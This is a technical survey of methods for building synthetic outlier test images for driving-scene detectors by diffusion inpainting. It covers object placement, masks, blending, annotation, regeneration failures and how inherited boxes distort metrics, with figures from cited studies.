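Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and the horizon is at row 450. A sheep 0.9 metres tall should be 225 pixels tall if its feet are at row 750, but only 75 pixels tall if they are at row 550. The pipelines that paint into free space use random or fixed box sizes instead of calculating the size this way, and rely on the model to paint a smaller object where needed. De Jorge and colleagues found that it does so to some extent. In the same region, it paints a bird much smaller than a garbage bin, but it also tends to fill the whole region. Lighting is less of a problem, since the model adapts the object to the scene, most noticeably at night.

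*ClimaOoD* (2025), a newer benchmark with more than 10,000 pairs of images and outlines, uses one module to position the anomaly consistently with the scene and a separate generator to change the weather.

An object's position also affects the test result. Mütze and colleagues took several scenes from Lost and Found, made 2,000 copies of each, and painted one random object into a 100 × 130 pixel box in each copy, with the boxes spread over the road. Grounding DINO missed many objects in some parts of a scene and found nearly all of them in others. The same happened when they painted only robots into a scene from NuImages, a set of labelled driving photographs. These blind spots varied with the scene, detector and search prompt. A test set with only one position per scene therefore partly measures how hard it is to detect an object there.

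### Replacing an object or painting on free road

A program can replace an object already in the scene instead of choosing an empty region. The dataset's labels give the object's box and class, so the program doesn't have to search for a suitable place. A box on the road that held a car is also a believable place for another object.

Mütze and colleagues used replacement for both of their main datasets. For the WordNet mixtures, they took test photographs from Lost and Found with exactly one annotated object of at least 3,000 pixels, roughly 55 × 55. Only 179 photographs qualified, so they edited each one 20 times to get 3,580 images. For the ChatGPT objects, they took front-camera photographs from NuImages and replaced a randomly chosen object that sufficiently overlapped the road. They then removed failed edits by hand, which left 4,102 images.

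The old object's box may be the wrong size for the new one. A hamster that fills a car's box is as large as a car, while one of natural size leaves most of the box empty.

Replacement also removes a known object from the scene. Ilyas and colleagues edited scenes to train detectors, replacing objects of five classes but not pedestrians or buses. In their NuImages training set, the number of annotated bicycles fell by 37%, from 2,285 to 1,447, and the number of cars by 18%. A tester who also wants to measure performance on known classes would lose examples in the same way, and the loss matters most for rare classes.

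For *Finding Dino*, Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) made test images for trains. No public set of railway scenes with unfamiliar objects existed, so they edited photographs from RailSem19, a collection taken from the front of trains and trams. They used Inpaint Anything, a tool that takes the coordinates of a point and replaces the object there with whatever a prompt names. Another limit is that this method works poorly where there is no plausible object to replace, such as on an empty track, where an obstacle would matter most.

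Painting on free road avoids this limit and keeps all the known objects. It also lets a tester put the same kind of object in many places, as in the experiment with the robots. But the program has to find the road and choose a suitable size, and the new object can cover lane markings or part of a kerb.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that the two approaches fail differently. On free road, the model may paint more road instead of the prompted object, and when it replaces a car, it may paint a different car.

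Ilyas and colleagues use both approaches in one pipeline. They scatter fixed-size boxes over the road area, which they take from the dataset's labels, and also replace some of the known objects. They add at most three outliers to an image and keep the centres of their crops at least 512 pixels apart so that the edits stay separate.

### Crops, masks and blending

Mütze and colleagues tried giving the model either the whole photograph or only a 512 × 512 pixel crop around the object. The crop produced smoother results and took much less computing time. Using the object's rectangular box as the mask gave unrealistically sharp edges, so they used an oval based on the box. An oval that touches all four sides of a box covers 79% of its area and leaves the original street in the corners.

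For the NuImages scenes, the crop size depended on the object's size. Objects of at least 256 pixels got a crop of 512 pixels, those between 128 and 256 got 256, and smaller ones got 128. The program enlarged the smaller crops to 512 pixels, so an object 100 pixels wide became 400 pixels wide. These fixed sizes work less well when the object nearly fills its crop. An object 250 pixels wide in a crop of 256 leaves only 3 pixels of street on either side, which gives the model little of the scene to match.

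The blurred outline of de Jorge and colleagues combines pasting and blending in one step. Let s be the outline from Grounded-SAM, with 1 for every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere. A Gaussian blur G turns it into the weight m of the new content at each pixel, and the original photograph gets the remaining 1 − m:

m = G(s)

Well inside a sheep, m is 1 and the new content replaces the old. On a straight edge, m is 0.5, so a sheep pixel with brightness 200 over road with brightness 100 becomes 150. Just outside the outline, m might be 0.2. If the model painted a shadow with brightness 50 there, on the same road, the final value is 90, so a faint trace of the shadow remains.

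A wide blur makes thin parts of the object partly transparent. If a sheep's leg is only as wide as the blur's standard deviation, m reaches just 0.38 in the middle of the leg, and the road shows through.

### Drawing the annotation

The simplest annotation is the box of the replaced object, which Mütze and colleagues kept for their edited scenes. The objects from the ChatGPT list were usually smaller than the old box, so even a perfect detection could fall below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. To compare the datasets, they lowered the threshold to 0.1. At that threshold, a tight box around a new object that fills only 15% of the old box counts as a hit, but so does a badly placed detection of an object that fills the whole box.

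Sinhamahapatra and colleagues annotate the new object itself, but without using its name. They give SAM the edited image and the stored coordinates of the replaced object, and take the outline that SAM returns. SAM outlines whatever is at that point, so the method does not check what the object is. If the inpainting model has painted another version of the old object, SAM will outline that. If the new object is small and misses the point, SAM may outline a piece of the background.

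Loiseau, de Jorge and their colleagues use Grounded-SAM to search for the object by name, which ties the annotation to what the prompt requested. De Jorge and colleagues say this also gives more accurate labels than a method that only separates foreground from background, which could not tell a bicycle from its rider. They reject an image if Grounded-SAM finds nothing. Ilyas and colleagues need only boxes, so they use Grounding DINO without SAM.

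All three groups search the crop instead of the full photograph. De Jorge and colleagues found that Grounded-SAM often marked other things when it searched the full image, while Ilyas and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often missed the new object there. A crop reduces both errors because it contains fewer other things and the object fills more of it.

The effect of an error in the outline depends on the pasting method. Suppose Grounded-SAM misses one of the sheep's legs. Loiseau and colleagues paste the whole crop, so the leg stays in the picture but is labelled as road. De Jorge and colleagues also use the outline for blending, so the original road largely replaces the leg. The annotation still matches the picture, but the sheep has only three legs.

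| Pipeline | Photographs | Region | Objects | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loiseau and colleagues | Cityscapes | random square in the lower three quarters | 42 names | outline, found by name |
| De Jorge and colleagues | Cityscapes, Indian scenes, bad weather or darkness | random region on the road | 25 names, plus 6 known classes | outline, found by name |
| Mütze and colleagues, WordNet | Lost and Found | existing obstacle | mixtures of up to four nouns | old box |
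| Mütze and colleagues, ChatGPT | NuImages | existing object on the road | 80 names | old box |
| Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | RailSem19 | existing object at a chosen point | text prompts | outline of whatever is at the point |
| Ilyas and colleagues | NuImages, Cityscapes, BDD100K | existing object or free road | 90 names | box, found by name |

### Adding lidar and video

These pipelines edit single photographs, but many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If a tester replaces a car with a sheep only in the photograph, the laser measurements still show a car. A system that combines camera and lidar data would receive contradictory inputs that no real sheep could produce.

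*Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (Buburuzan, 2025) presents MObI, a method that edits the camera image and the lidar data together. The user supplies one photograph of the object to insert and a three-dimensional box that sets its position, size and orientation. The object's size in the image then follows from its physical size and its distance from the camera, which solves the scale problem of a flat mask. The thesis places its examples with open-world objects under future work, so MObI is not yet an established source of outliers.

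In a video, the inserted object must stay in the scene and move believably. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) inserts three-dimensional models into driving videos. Before insertion, a multimodal language model checks whether the scene has an unobstructed straight path and enough room for a vehicle-sized object. Automatically keeping the object on drivable ground and away from other road users throughout the video remains an open problem.

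*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video for closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's actions change what its camera sees next. The model normally follows a map in which a box represents each moving object. A tester can edit an unusual animal into the first frame and let the model generate the rest, but this often causes visual artefacts and inconsistent motion because the animal is missing from the map. The developers therefore trained the model to use the first frame, the preceding video and the surroundings, as well as the boxes, to infer how an object should persist and move. An inserted animal can then carry over more naturally into later frames.

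## When the edited object keeps too much of the original

An inpainting model that should replace an object sometimes paints the same kind of object again. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues' pipeline, Stable Diffusion received a street scene with a masked car and a prompt for an unusual object, and painted another car. Without a correction, the dataset would have labelled this car as an outlier.

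When the group detected that inpainting had regenerated the original object, they restored the original photograph and did not try again. Their dataset therefore has 11% fewer outliers than inpainting attempts.

### What the 11% figure measures

The figure depends on Grounding DINO, which Ilyas and colleagues used to search each crop for both the requested object and the old one, for example "penguin" and "car". If it returned "car", they counted the edit as a regeneration. They reviewed some of the resulting annotations by hand but give no error rate for the automatic check, which could err in both directions. A second car in the background might make it return "car" even if the penguin came out well, and a car with black and white patches might pass as a penguin.

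The group replaced 9,952 cars and found a car again in 1,307 cases, or 13%. The overall rate of 11% may be lower because the pipeline also paints on free road, where there is no old object to regenerate. If the 11% refers to the main training set, with its 15,604 outliers, about 1,900 edits reverted, and cars make up two thirds of them.

The 11% excludes misshapen penguins and regions where the model painted no recognisable object, which the group handled separately. It also applies only to one model, one list of 90 object names and one way of cropping. It does not show why the cars reappeared.

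Most research on the causes studies object removal, where the user wants an empty background instead of a new object. The causes it identifies also apply to replacement, since the same cues can bring back a car in both tasks. However, replacement can't be assumed to fail at the same rate, because its prompt for a sheep counteracts the cues for a car, and removal has no such prompt.

### Remains of the car in the starting latent

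The noise schedule implies that a denoising strength below 1 leaves a weakened copy of the original car in the starting latent, and the model may paint another car from it. Starting from pure noise removes this cause and makes the result resemble the input less, which is what the tester wants here.

### Remains of the car at the edge of the mask

A mask that closely follows the car's outline can leave a thin rim of the car unmasked. The model treats this rim as part of the scene and may extend it into the masked area.

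In *Adversarial Scene Editing*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2018) measured the effect with a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator. They removed people from photographs using masks from Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, and showed 100 edited images to human judges. A removal counted as successful only if three judges agreed that they saw no person. With the original masks, 30% of removals succeeded. When they dilated the masks, enlarging them on all sides by about 3 pixels, 73% succeeded. The images were 128 pixels wide, so this dilation corresponds to about 12 pixels in a 512-pixel crop.

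Over all 20 classes in the experiment, dilating the masks raised the share of cases in which the edit removed a wrong object from 6% to 10%, and lowered the PSNR of the edited image from 25.6 to 24.1 dB. Hand-drawn masks gave more accurate outlines but did not help. A classifier still recognised the old object in 34% of cases with hand-drawn masks, compared with 25% with dilated masks.

In *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal*, Shimosato and Ukita (2024) pasted people into photographs, so they knew both the exact mask and the true background. They then made the mask slightly too small or too large and measured the PSNR of the filled image.

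| Mask | PSNR, mask up to 10% of image | PSNR, mask 30–40% of image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels too small | 26.75 dB | 14.44 dB |
| exact | 32.31 dB | 19.21 dB |
| 2 pixels too large | 31.89 dB | 18.96 dB |
| 8 pixels too large | 30.70 dB | 18.07 dB |

For the smaller masks, leaving out 2 pixels of the person multiplied the mean squared error by 3.6, while including 2 extra pixels of background raised it by only 10%. It is therefore safer to make a mask too large than too small. This network was not a diffusion model either, and a pasted person casts no shadow, so the figures could be quite different for a car edited with Stable Diffusion.

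Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend dilating masks by 5 to 20 pixels. Dilating a 100 × 60 pixel mask by 5 pixels on every side increases its area by 28%, and dilating it by 20 pixels increases it by 133%. The model has to generate all the street in this extra area, including any lane marking or kerb. *What Shape Is Optimal for Masks in Text Removal?* (2025) also warns that a mask much broader than the object worsens the inpainting, but adds that the tightest mask is not always best.

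The useful dilation, in pixels, depends on how much the program enlarges the crop. If it enlarges a 128-pixel crop to 512 pixels, a dilation of 20 pixels in the enlarged crop covers only 5 pixels of the photograph. A dilation of 5 pixels in the enlarged crop is narrower than one of Stable Diffusion's latent cells, so it may do little more than compensate for the coarse latent mask.

An oval mask can have the same problem as a tight one, because the wheels and bumper of a car seen from behind reach into the corners of its bounding box. A tester who uses ovals should make them larger than the box.

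### The outline of the mask

Even if no pixel of the car remains, the shape of the hole can lead an inpainting model to draw a car again. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, call this mask-shape bias. In their examples, several models filled the hole with an object that matched its shape, sometimes the very object they should have removed. Yuan and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

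Their remedy is to train the model to make the same prediction for different masks over the same object. One variant dilates the mask. The other replaces it with the smallest rectangle around it or adds random shapes to it. The training objective is

total loss = reconstruction loss + 2 · (D_dilated + D_reshaped)

where each D is the squared difference between the noise predicted with the original mask and the noise predicted with the changed mask. A model that relies on the silhouette makes different predictions for different masks, which increases the loss.

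On 300 test images with a known background, the trained model reached a PSNR of 29.7 dB, compared with 28.5 dB for the inpainting version of SDXL. This suggests better removal on average, but PSNR also depends on texture and colour, so it does not measure how many regenerations the training prevented. Training requires a prediction for each of three masks instead of one.

A tester can apply the same idea without training a model by masking the car's whole bounding box, although the inpainting model then also repaints the street in the corners. The box still has the old object's proportions, and a low, wide box on a road suits a car, while a tall, narrow one suits a pedestrian. Extending the box unevenly, for example upwards for a giraffe, would hide this cue too and give the new object a more suitable space.

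### Shadows and reflections

A mask around a car usually leaves out its shadow. Wang, Yu and colleagues explain that a model may then recreate the object because a shadow without an object would look unrealistic. They list this among several causes but do not measure it separately. A reflection on a wet road could have the same effect.

One remedy is to mask the shadow as well, but tools such as Segment Anything outline objects, so the tester has to find the shadow another way. The larger mask also covers more road, and the model must paint a new shadow that fits the sheep and the direction of the sunlight.

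Zhou and colleagues trained their removal model to find an object's shadow and reflection on its own. To build the training data, they compared pairs of photographs with and without an object and marked every region that differed. Subtracting the object's outline from these regions leaves its shadow and reflection. In the second phase of training, the model often received only the object's outline as a mask but had to restore the background under the shadow too. The model also predicts a soft map of how strongly to replace each part of the image, and this map can extend beyond the mask.

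In a test scene, pasting the original pixels back outside the mask would also bring back the car's shadow. The tester would have to paste according to the model's soft map instead, and could no longer guarantee that everything outside a known region is unchanged.

### Similar objects nearby

In a row of parked cars, the cars next to the mask can also influence what fills it. The network's self-attention uses the same formula as the cross-attention for the prompt, but its keys and values come from the image, so each location can take in information from every other location.

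Suppose a location inside the mask has a match score of 3 with a neighbouring car and 1 each with the road and a wall. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 79%, 11% and 11%, so the location takes most of its information from the car.

*PixelMan* (Jiang, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2024) moves an object within a photograph and fills the place it left. To keep the object from reappearing there, it sets the match scores with similar objects to minus infinity, which gives those objects a weight of zero. In the example above, the road and the wall would then have weights of 50% each.

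The group tested this on 100 photographs. Without the block, their method often failed to remove the object from its old place. They also had a model caption each photograph before and after the edit and measured how similar the two captions were, since an unwanted extra orange can change the caption. With the block, the similarity rose from 0.891 to 0.946, but the PSNR of the background fell from 27.4 to 26.4 dB, so the rest of the photograph changed slightly more.

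The experiment does not isolate the effect of neighbouring objects, because the program also blocked attention to the old object, which was still in the input, and to its copy in the new place. Blocking any of the three could account for the improvement.

Blocking attention requires changes to the network's code. It is simpler to replace only cars that stand alone, or to crop the neighbours out of the photograph. But replacing only isolated cars makes the test set less crowded than real traffic, and cropping gives the model less of the scene from which to infer light and perspective.

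### The likeliest filling for a piece of road

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartEraser*, show a case in which a model was supposed to remove a car but painted a new one on the road. They attribute such failures to the blank region in the model's input. The model has only the surroundings to go on, so it fills the gap with something that suits them. A car is likely on a road even if there are no shadows or other cars.

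Their remedy is to leave the object visible and mark it with the mask. To train the model, they pasted objects into real photographs and used the untouched photographs as the correct answers, which gave them about a million examples. Because the correct answer never contains the pasted object, the model learns to remove whatever is under the mask. In ordinary inpainting training, the masked content is itself the correct answer, so a model that could see it would learn to copy it.

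Such a model only removes things, so a tester would need a second model to add the sheep to the empty road. One method in the *PixelMan* comparison similarly uses Stable Diffusion 2 to fill the object's old place and a model called AnyDoor to insert the object elsewhere. This took 100 runs of the network and about 15 seconds per image. Using two models can also introduce compression errors twice, and if the first model leaves a smudge on the road, the second will treat it as part of the scene.

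Wang, Yu and colleagues discourage invented objects differently, by first running a masked autoencoder, a network that predicts hidden parts of an image. Because its training minimises the squared error, its best prediction is the average of all plausible fillings. For a gap in a road, this is a blurry patch of asphalt, because cars of different shapes and colours largely average out. The diffusion model then uses the prediction as guidance and adds the detail.

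They tested this by asking people to count unwanted objects in the results for a set of 2,000 images.

| Model | Images with unwanted objects |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting, prompt "background" | 274 |
| the same model with the autoencoder's guidance | 87 |
| FLUX Fill | 27 |
| FLUX Fill with improved guidance | 5 |

A vision-language model counted more unwanted objects than people did (675 for the first model and 72 for FLUX Fill), but it ranked the models in the same order. The newer FLUX Fill invented far fewer objects even without help. However, the task was to fill in background, so the table does not show how often either model would turn a car into a sheep.

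The serious drawback of this remedy for outlier tests is that the tester can no longer ask for a particular object, such as a sheep, because the guidance replaces the text prompt. At most, the method could clear the road before another model adds the object.

A negative prompt is easier to combine with replacement. The tester can put "car" in the negative prompt, and guidance then pushes the prediction away from cars and towards the sheep. PowerPaint, a model that Jiang, Wang and colleagues describe, removes objects with a related method, using a learned prompt for filling in background as the positive prompt and one for painting objects as the negative prompt. Neither paper measures how well a negative prompt prevents a car from returning.

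### Prompt neglect

All these cues affect the result more when the prompt is weak. In prompt neglect, the generator fails to produce what the prompt describes and instead fills the region based on its surroundings, for example with empty road or a new car.

Wang, Yu and colleagues trace the problem partly to training. The model has to restore an object hidden by the mask, but the caption describes the whole image and may not mention that object. The model can therefore learn to produce objects from certain patterns of random noise, regardless of the caption. They also point to residual connections, which add a network layer's input to its output. If the prompt contributes little to that sum, a different prompt barely changes the picture.

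The tester can increase the weight of the prompt, but Wang, Yu and colleagues warn that this often makes the picture look worse. They consider it more effective to change how the prompt enters the layers, which requires modifying the model. Training with masks that hide whole objects also helps, as the comparison with Imagen Editor showed, but the tester must then train a model or find one trained this way.

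The tester can also try again with different noise. If attempts failed independently at the 13% rate for cars, two attempts would both fail in only 1.7% of cases. The real rate is probably higher, because both attempts have the same mask, shadow and neighbouring cars. Changing the mask between attempts is therefore better than changing only the noise.

Ilyas and colleagues chose to drop failed edits, which takes less computing time but can make the dataset less varied. If "styrofoam" edits fail more often than "elephant" edits, the finished dataset will contain less styrofoam than the tester intended. It will also contain fewer edits than intended in places where cars are hard to replace, such as dense rows of parked cars.

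### Hybrids of the old object and the new one

A replacement can also fail partially: the model may paint a sheep with the outline of a car, or a car with a woolly surface. These hybrids can have the same causes as full regenerations. A strength below 1 can preserve the car's colour and broad shape, an undersized mask can preserve a wheel, and a car-shaped mask can force the sheep into the car's outline.

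*HarmonPaint* (2025) shows how the mask influences a new object, using the prompt "butterfly" with masks of various shapes. When the mask roughly resembled a butterfly, the painted wings followed its outline. When the mask was simpler and unrelated to butterflies, the method still painted plausible shapes within it. These are selected examples from a single prompt, but they suggest that a new object can adapt to an old outline and remain recognisable. A sheep's shape is less flexible than that of a butterfly seen from above, so a long, low mask may give it an unnatural body.

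If an outlier is defined as an object outside the known classes, a sheep with a car-like outline is a valid outlier because people would still call it a sheep. It may be easier or harder to detect than a normal sheep, depending on the detector. A woolly car is still a car and should not be labeled an outlier.

Under the definition, it is unclear whether a sheep's head on a car's body is an outlier. Strictly, the object belongs to no known class, so it is one. But a detector that reports a car has recognised something that is really in the picture, which is not the mistake the test is meant to expose. A practical rule is to ask how the annotators of the detector's training data would have labelled the object. If they would probably disagree, it is best to leave the object out of the score.

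If a test only measures whether a detector finds the object, as with the WordNet mixtures of Mütze and colleagues, a partly car-like object is harmless as long as it is visible. It becomes a problem when the test measures whether the detector can tell known objects from unknown ones.

If an edit puts a complete sheep in front of a bumper left over from the original car, the scene contains two objects, and the bumper belongs to a known class. The tester should repair the edit or mark the bumper as an area to ignore, because a detector that reports a car there is correct. If the edit turns a car into a truck, it has changed the class but has not produced an outlier for a detector trained to recognize trucks.

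The 11% and 13% figures do not separate hybrids from full regenerations. Grounding DINO could assign only one of two names, so some hybrids were probably counted as cars and others kept in the dataset as outliers.

### Failure rates of newer editors

Ilyas and colleagues got their figures from a Stable Diffusion inpainting model from 2023 or earlier, and editing models from 2025 and 2026 follow instructions better. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often these newer models regenerate a known object in a street scene.

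General benchmarks come closest. *Edit-Compass &amp; EditReward-Compass* (2026) treats replacing a subject as a task of its own, separate from adding or removing one. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) measures success by type of instruction over three successive edits. In the benchmark's complex mode, the results for the first edit varied enormously between four types of instruction:

| Editor | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
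|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 13% | 98% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 20% | 98% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 12% | 98% |

An editor's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it replaces objects. Even a success rate for replacement alone would not show how failed edits affect an outlier test, because a failed edit could contain the old object, a hybrid, an empty road or a badly drawn sheep, and each affects the test differently.

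When an instruction editor works without a mask, no mask outline can suggest a car. But an editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext uses the whole photograph as a reference, including the car, its shadow and nearby objects. This may help the editor identify what to replace, as in *SmartEraser*, or it may carry features of the car over into the new object.

A tester can estimate how often a particular editor regenerates the original object from a small sample. If people check 200 randomly chosen replacements and find 26 regenerated cars, the estimate is 13%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Counting hybrids and empty regions separately in the same sample would also help the tester choose which remedy to try first.

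## When the edit changes too much

An edit can remove every trace of the parked car and still produce a bad test image. The inpainting model may leave the road empty or paint something that nobody can identify. Even if it paints a convincing sheep, the annotation may be the wrong size, or the rest of the street may have unwanted changes. Edits that are meant to keep a car in its class, such as adding snow to the scene, fail if people can no longer recognise the car.

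### Objects that vanish or become unrecognisable

Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025), in *Dream-Box*, used a single number, σ, to control how strange a replacement looks. They were making training images for a detector, but a test set made this way would have the same faults. Their program takes photographs from Pascal VOC, uses each object's bounding box as a mask and has Stable Diffusion 2 paint an odd version of the object there. The prompt starts as the embedding of the class name, which is the text encoder's numerical version of a word such as "dog". The program then adds noise to it:

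prompt embedding = embedding of "dog" + σ · noise

The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplied by σ, so a larger σ moves the prompt further from "dog". If the numbers in the embedding also have a typical size of 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is about 1/√(1 + σ²). A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

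| σ | Similarity to the class name, under this assumption | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | looks like the original class |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | looks like the original class |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | looks like the original class |
| 2.5 | 0.37 | strange, with some resemblance to the original class |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | no identifiable object |

Of the five values of σ, 2.5 produced the best detector. Even at this value, one bus looked like an ordinary bus and one bottle was unrecognisable. In another example of the method, a dog disappeared. The same amount of noise can evidently be too little for one object and too much for another, so searching for a better σ would not fix the problem.

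The best detector in this sweep was also not very good. Its AUROC was 79.3%, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID objects, it accepted 65.0% of outliers. Isaac-Medina and Breckon got better results, 80.4% and 59.4%, by replacing the noise with 20 handwritten prompts, such as one for a transparent, softly glowing version of the object. The energy score, an existing method that computes a single number from the detector's class scores and uses no synthetic outliers, reached 83.7% and 56.9%.

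Isaac-Medina and Breckon think the handwritten prompts worked better because the objects they produced stayed closer to the known classes. This closeness would be a disadvantage in a test. A dog with a strange surface may help a detector learn where the class "dog" ends, but many people would still call it a dog, so the expected answer "unknown" would be wrong.

The dog probably vanished because a very noisy embedding no longer describes anything in particular. The model can then use only the surroundings, as in prompt neglect, and fills the region with background. Isaac-Medina and Breckon train the part of the detector that proposes boxes to treat every edited region as an object, so where the dog vanished, it wrongly learns to propose a box on empty ground.

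Isaac-Medina and Breckon noticed that Stable Diffusion 2 also sometimes erased an object when its mask was very small, so they replaced only objects with boxes of more than 2,000 pixels. A square box of that area is 45 pixels wide and covers about 31 latent cells without enlargement. Enlarging a 128-pixel crop to 512 pixels would increase the box's coverage to about 500 cells.

A minimum size avoids many failed edits, but it also removes distant objects from the test set. With a camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, a sheep 0.9 metres tall appears 45 pixels tall when its feet are 60 pixels below the horizon. A detector should ideally find a sheep at that distance, while the vehicle still has time to brake.

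Mütze and colleagues set a higher limit of 3,000 pixels, partly so that people could judge the result by eye. They still found edits with no new object, where the model had only changed the background slightly or removed the old object, and they discarded these by hand. Their WordNet dataset started with 3,580 images and their results cover 3,539. If failed edits account for the whole difference, 1.1% of the edits failed. The prompts may have helped, because they mixed random nouns and almost any visible object was therefore acceptable. An edit that has to produce a specific object, such as a recognisable penguin, can fail in more ways.

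Replacing an object with one of a different class is still difficult for newer editors. In *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models such as Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 to build PIXAR, a benchmark for detecting edited photographs. A vision-language model first scored each image for realism. Human reviewers then checked the images that scored at least 9 out of 10 and kept those they rated at least 4 out of 5.

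| Edit | Share that passed human review |
|---|---|
| replacement with an object of the same class | about 90% |
| replacement with an object of a different class | about 70% |
| removal | about 55% |

The automatic stage had already widened the gap, leaving the success rate for replacements with a different class at only about a fifth of the rate for the same class. Turning a car into a sheep is therefore much harder than turning it into another car, but another car is of no use in an outlier test. These rates measure realism in everyday photographs, so faults such as poor blending also count as failures. The failure rate for street scenes could be higher or lower.

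### Annotations that no longer fit

A detector can score poorly even on a well-painted object if the annotation belongs to the object it replaced. Mütze and colleagues kept the old boxes as annotations. In one of their results, Grounding DINO's average precision (AP) fell from 0.55 on 179 real photographs from Lost and Found to 0.20 on the edited versions with WordNet mixtures. Its AUPRC hardly changed, from 0.65 to 0.66.

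The lower AP surprised Mütze and colleagues because the new objects were clearly visible. Ill-fitting boxes explain the numbers better than a lack of photorealism, which they suggested as a possible reason. The AUPRC here uses only the IoU threshold of 0.5, while the AP averages over ten thresholds up to 0.95 and so also depends on how closely the two boxes match.

Suppose a new object is 80% as wide and as tall as the old one. A perfect box around it has an IoU of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the old box. This is a hit at thresholds of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, but a miss at the other seven. A detector that drew perfect boxes around such objects would get a full score at the lowest threshold but an average recall of only 0.3.

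Grounding DINO's results follow this pattern. At a confidence threshold of 0.1 and an IoU above 0.5, it found 154 of the 179 real objects (86%) and 2,957 of the 3,539 synthetic ones (84%). Its average recall over the ten IoU thresholds was 0.74 on real objects and 0.33 on synthetic ones. It found the synthetic objects about as often as the real ones, but its boxes around them rarely matched the annotations closely.

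Mütze and colleagues also calculated the AUPRC with an IoU threshold of 0.1, which tolerates most mismatches. The table below gives their results for Grounding DINO and three other open-vocabulary detectors, each with the search prompt that worked best on the real photographs.

| Detector | AUPRC at IoU 0.5, real → synthetic | AUPRC at IoU 0.1, real → synthetic | AP, real → synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
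| Grounding DINO | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.20 |
| OmDet | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 0.29 → 0.12 |
| MDETR | 0.36 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
| YOLO-World | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.49 → 0.09 |

With the threshold lowered to 0.1, Grounding DINO and OmDet did better on synthetic objects than on real ones, and most of MDETR's deficit disappeared. Lowering the threshold would not have helped these three detectors so much if unrealistic objects had been hard for them to find. YOLO-World's AUPRC was still far lower on synthetic objects than on real ones, so it must have missed many of the synthetic objects or given them low confidence. A lack of realism or the strangeness of the mixtures could partly explain YOLO-World's result.

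The gap between AUPRC and AP was even larger on the NuImages scenes, where the new objects were usually smaller than the old boxes. Grounding DINO had an AUPRC of 0.91 at the 0.1 threshold but an AP of 0.15.

A detector may still draw a poor box around an unrealistic object if the object has soft edges or if it is unclear where a strange mixture ends. Drawing new ground-truth boxes by hand on a few hundred of the edited images and recalculating the AP could separate the two explanations. If the AP returned to about 0.55, the old annotations would account for the whole drop.

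Inherited boxes can also make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose the old box measures 100 × 100 pixels and the new object fills only the central 60 × 60. A detector that draws a perfect box around the new object gets an IoU of 0.36 and fails at the usual threshold, while one that draws a loose 80 × 80 box gets 0.64 and passes.

### Changes to the rest of the street

De Jorge and colleagues blend their edits with a blurred outline, which limits the damage to lane markings and road texture. Their extra pass through an image-to-image model made some signs illegible. To test this pass, they asked people to compare its results with those of the blurred outline alone.

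| Judgment of the extra pass | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| no significant improvement | 71% |
| artefacts made the image significantly less realistic | 25% |
| participants preferred it | 4% |

When the difference was clear, the extra pass made the image worse about six times out of seven, and the group dropped it. The damaged signs included a green road sign reading "Hotel Austria" and a square sign with a picture of a bicycle.

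Damage to signs is a particular problem because traffic signs are a known class in Cityscapes, so if a detector flags a garbled sign, it counts as a false alarm. People judging the realism of a whole scene could easily miss such a sign if they are looking at the new object.

The pipeline of Loiseau and colleagues also adds noise and denoises again after inpainting. The study by de Jorge and colleagues is a good reason to compare images with and without this step before using it on thousands of scenes. It does not prove that the step does more harm than good in this pipeline, because the amount of noise and the area affected may differ.

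Comparing the photograph before and after an edit makes such changes visible. To build PIXAR, Shang and colleagues calculated the difference for every pixel and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold τ:

changed = 1 if |original − edited| > τ, otherwise 0

In their examples, many pixels inside a mask stayed the same or changed very little, while halos, colour bleeding and lighting changes extended beyond it. Benchmarks that treat the mask as the edited area therefore mislabel some pixels both inside and outside it.

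A difference map depends heavily on its threshold, τ. Shang and colleagues use 0.05, which is about 13 levels on a 0–255 brightness scale if colours range from 0 to 1. The original Stable Diffusion's autoencoder has a typical error of about 14 levels even on an unedited photograph. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 37% of the colour values in an unedited photograph would exceed the threshold after encoding and decoding. With FLUX's autoencoder, which has a typical error of 7 levels, the share would be about 7%. A tester who uses an older model would have to raise τ or first paste back the original pixels to keep the map from showing mostly compression errors.

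Editors that return a complete new picture can also shift the scene. Shang and colleagues found that some, including Gemini, do not keep a requested resolution, so the new picture may not line up with the original. The researchers match features in both pictures, estimate how one maps onto the other and warp the new picture to fit the original before they compare pixels.

Misalignment would damage an outlier test in another way, because the labels of all the other objects in the photograph would no longer fit. Suppose the scene shifts 5 pixels sideways and a distant pedestrian is 10 pixels wide. The old and new positions share 5 of the 15 columns they cover together, so even a perfect detection would have an IoU of only 0.33 with the old label. The test would count the pedestrian as missed, although the edit was supposed to change only a car.

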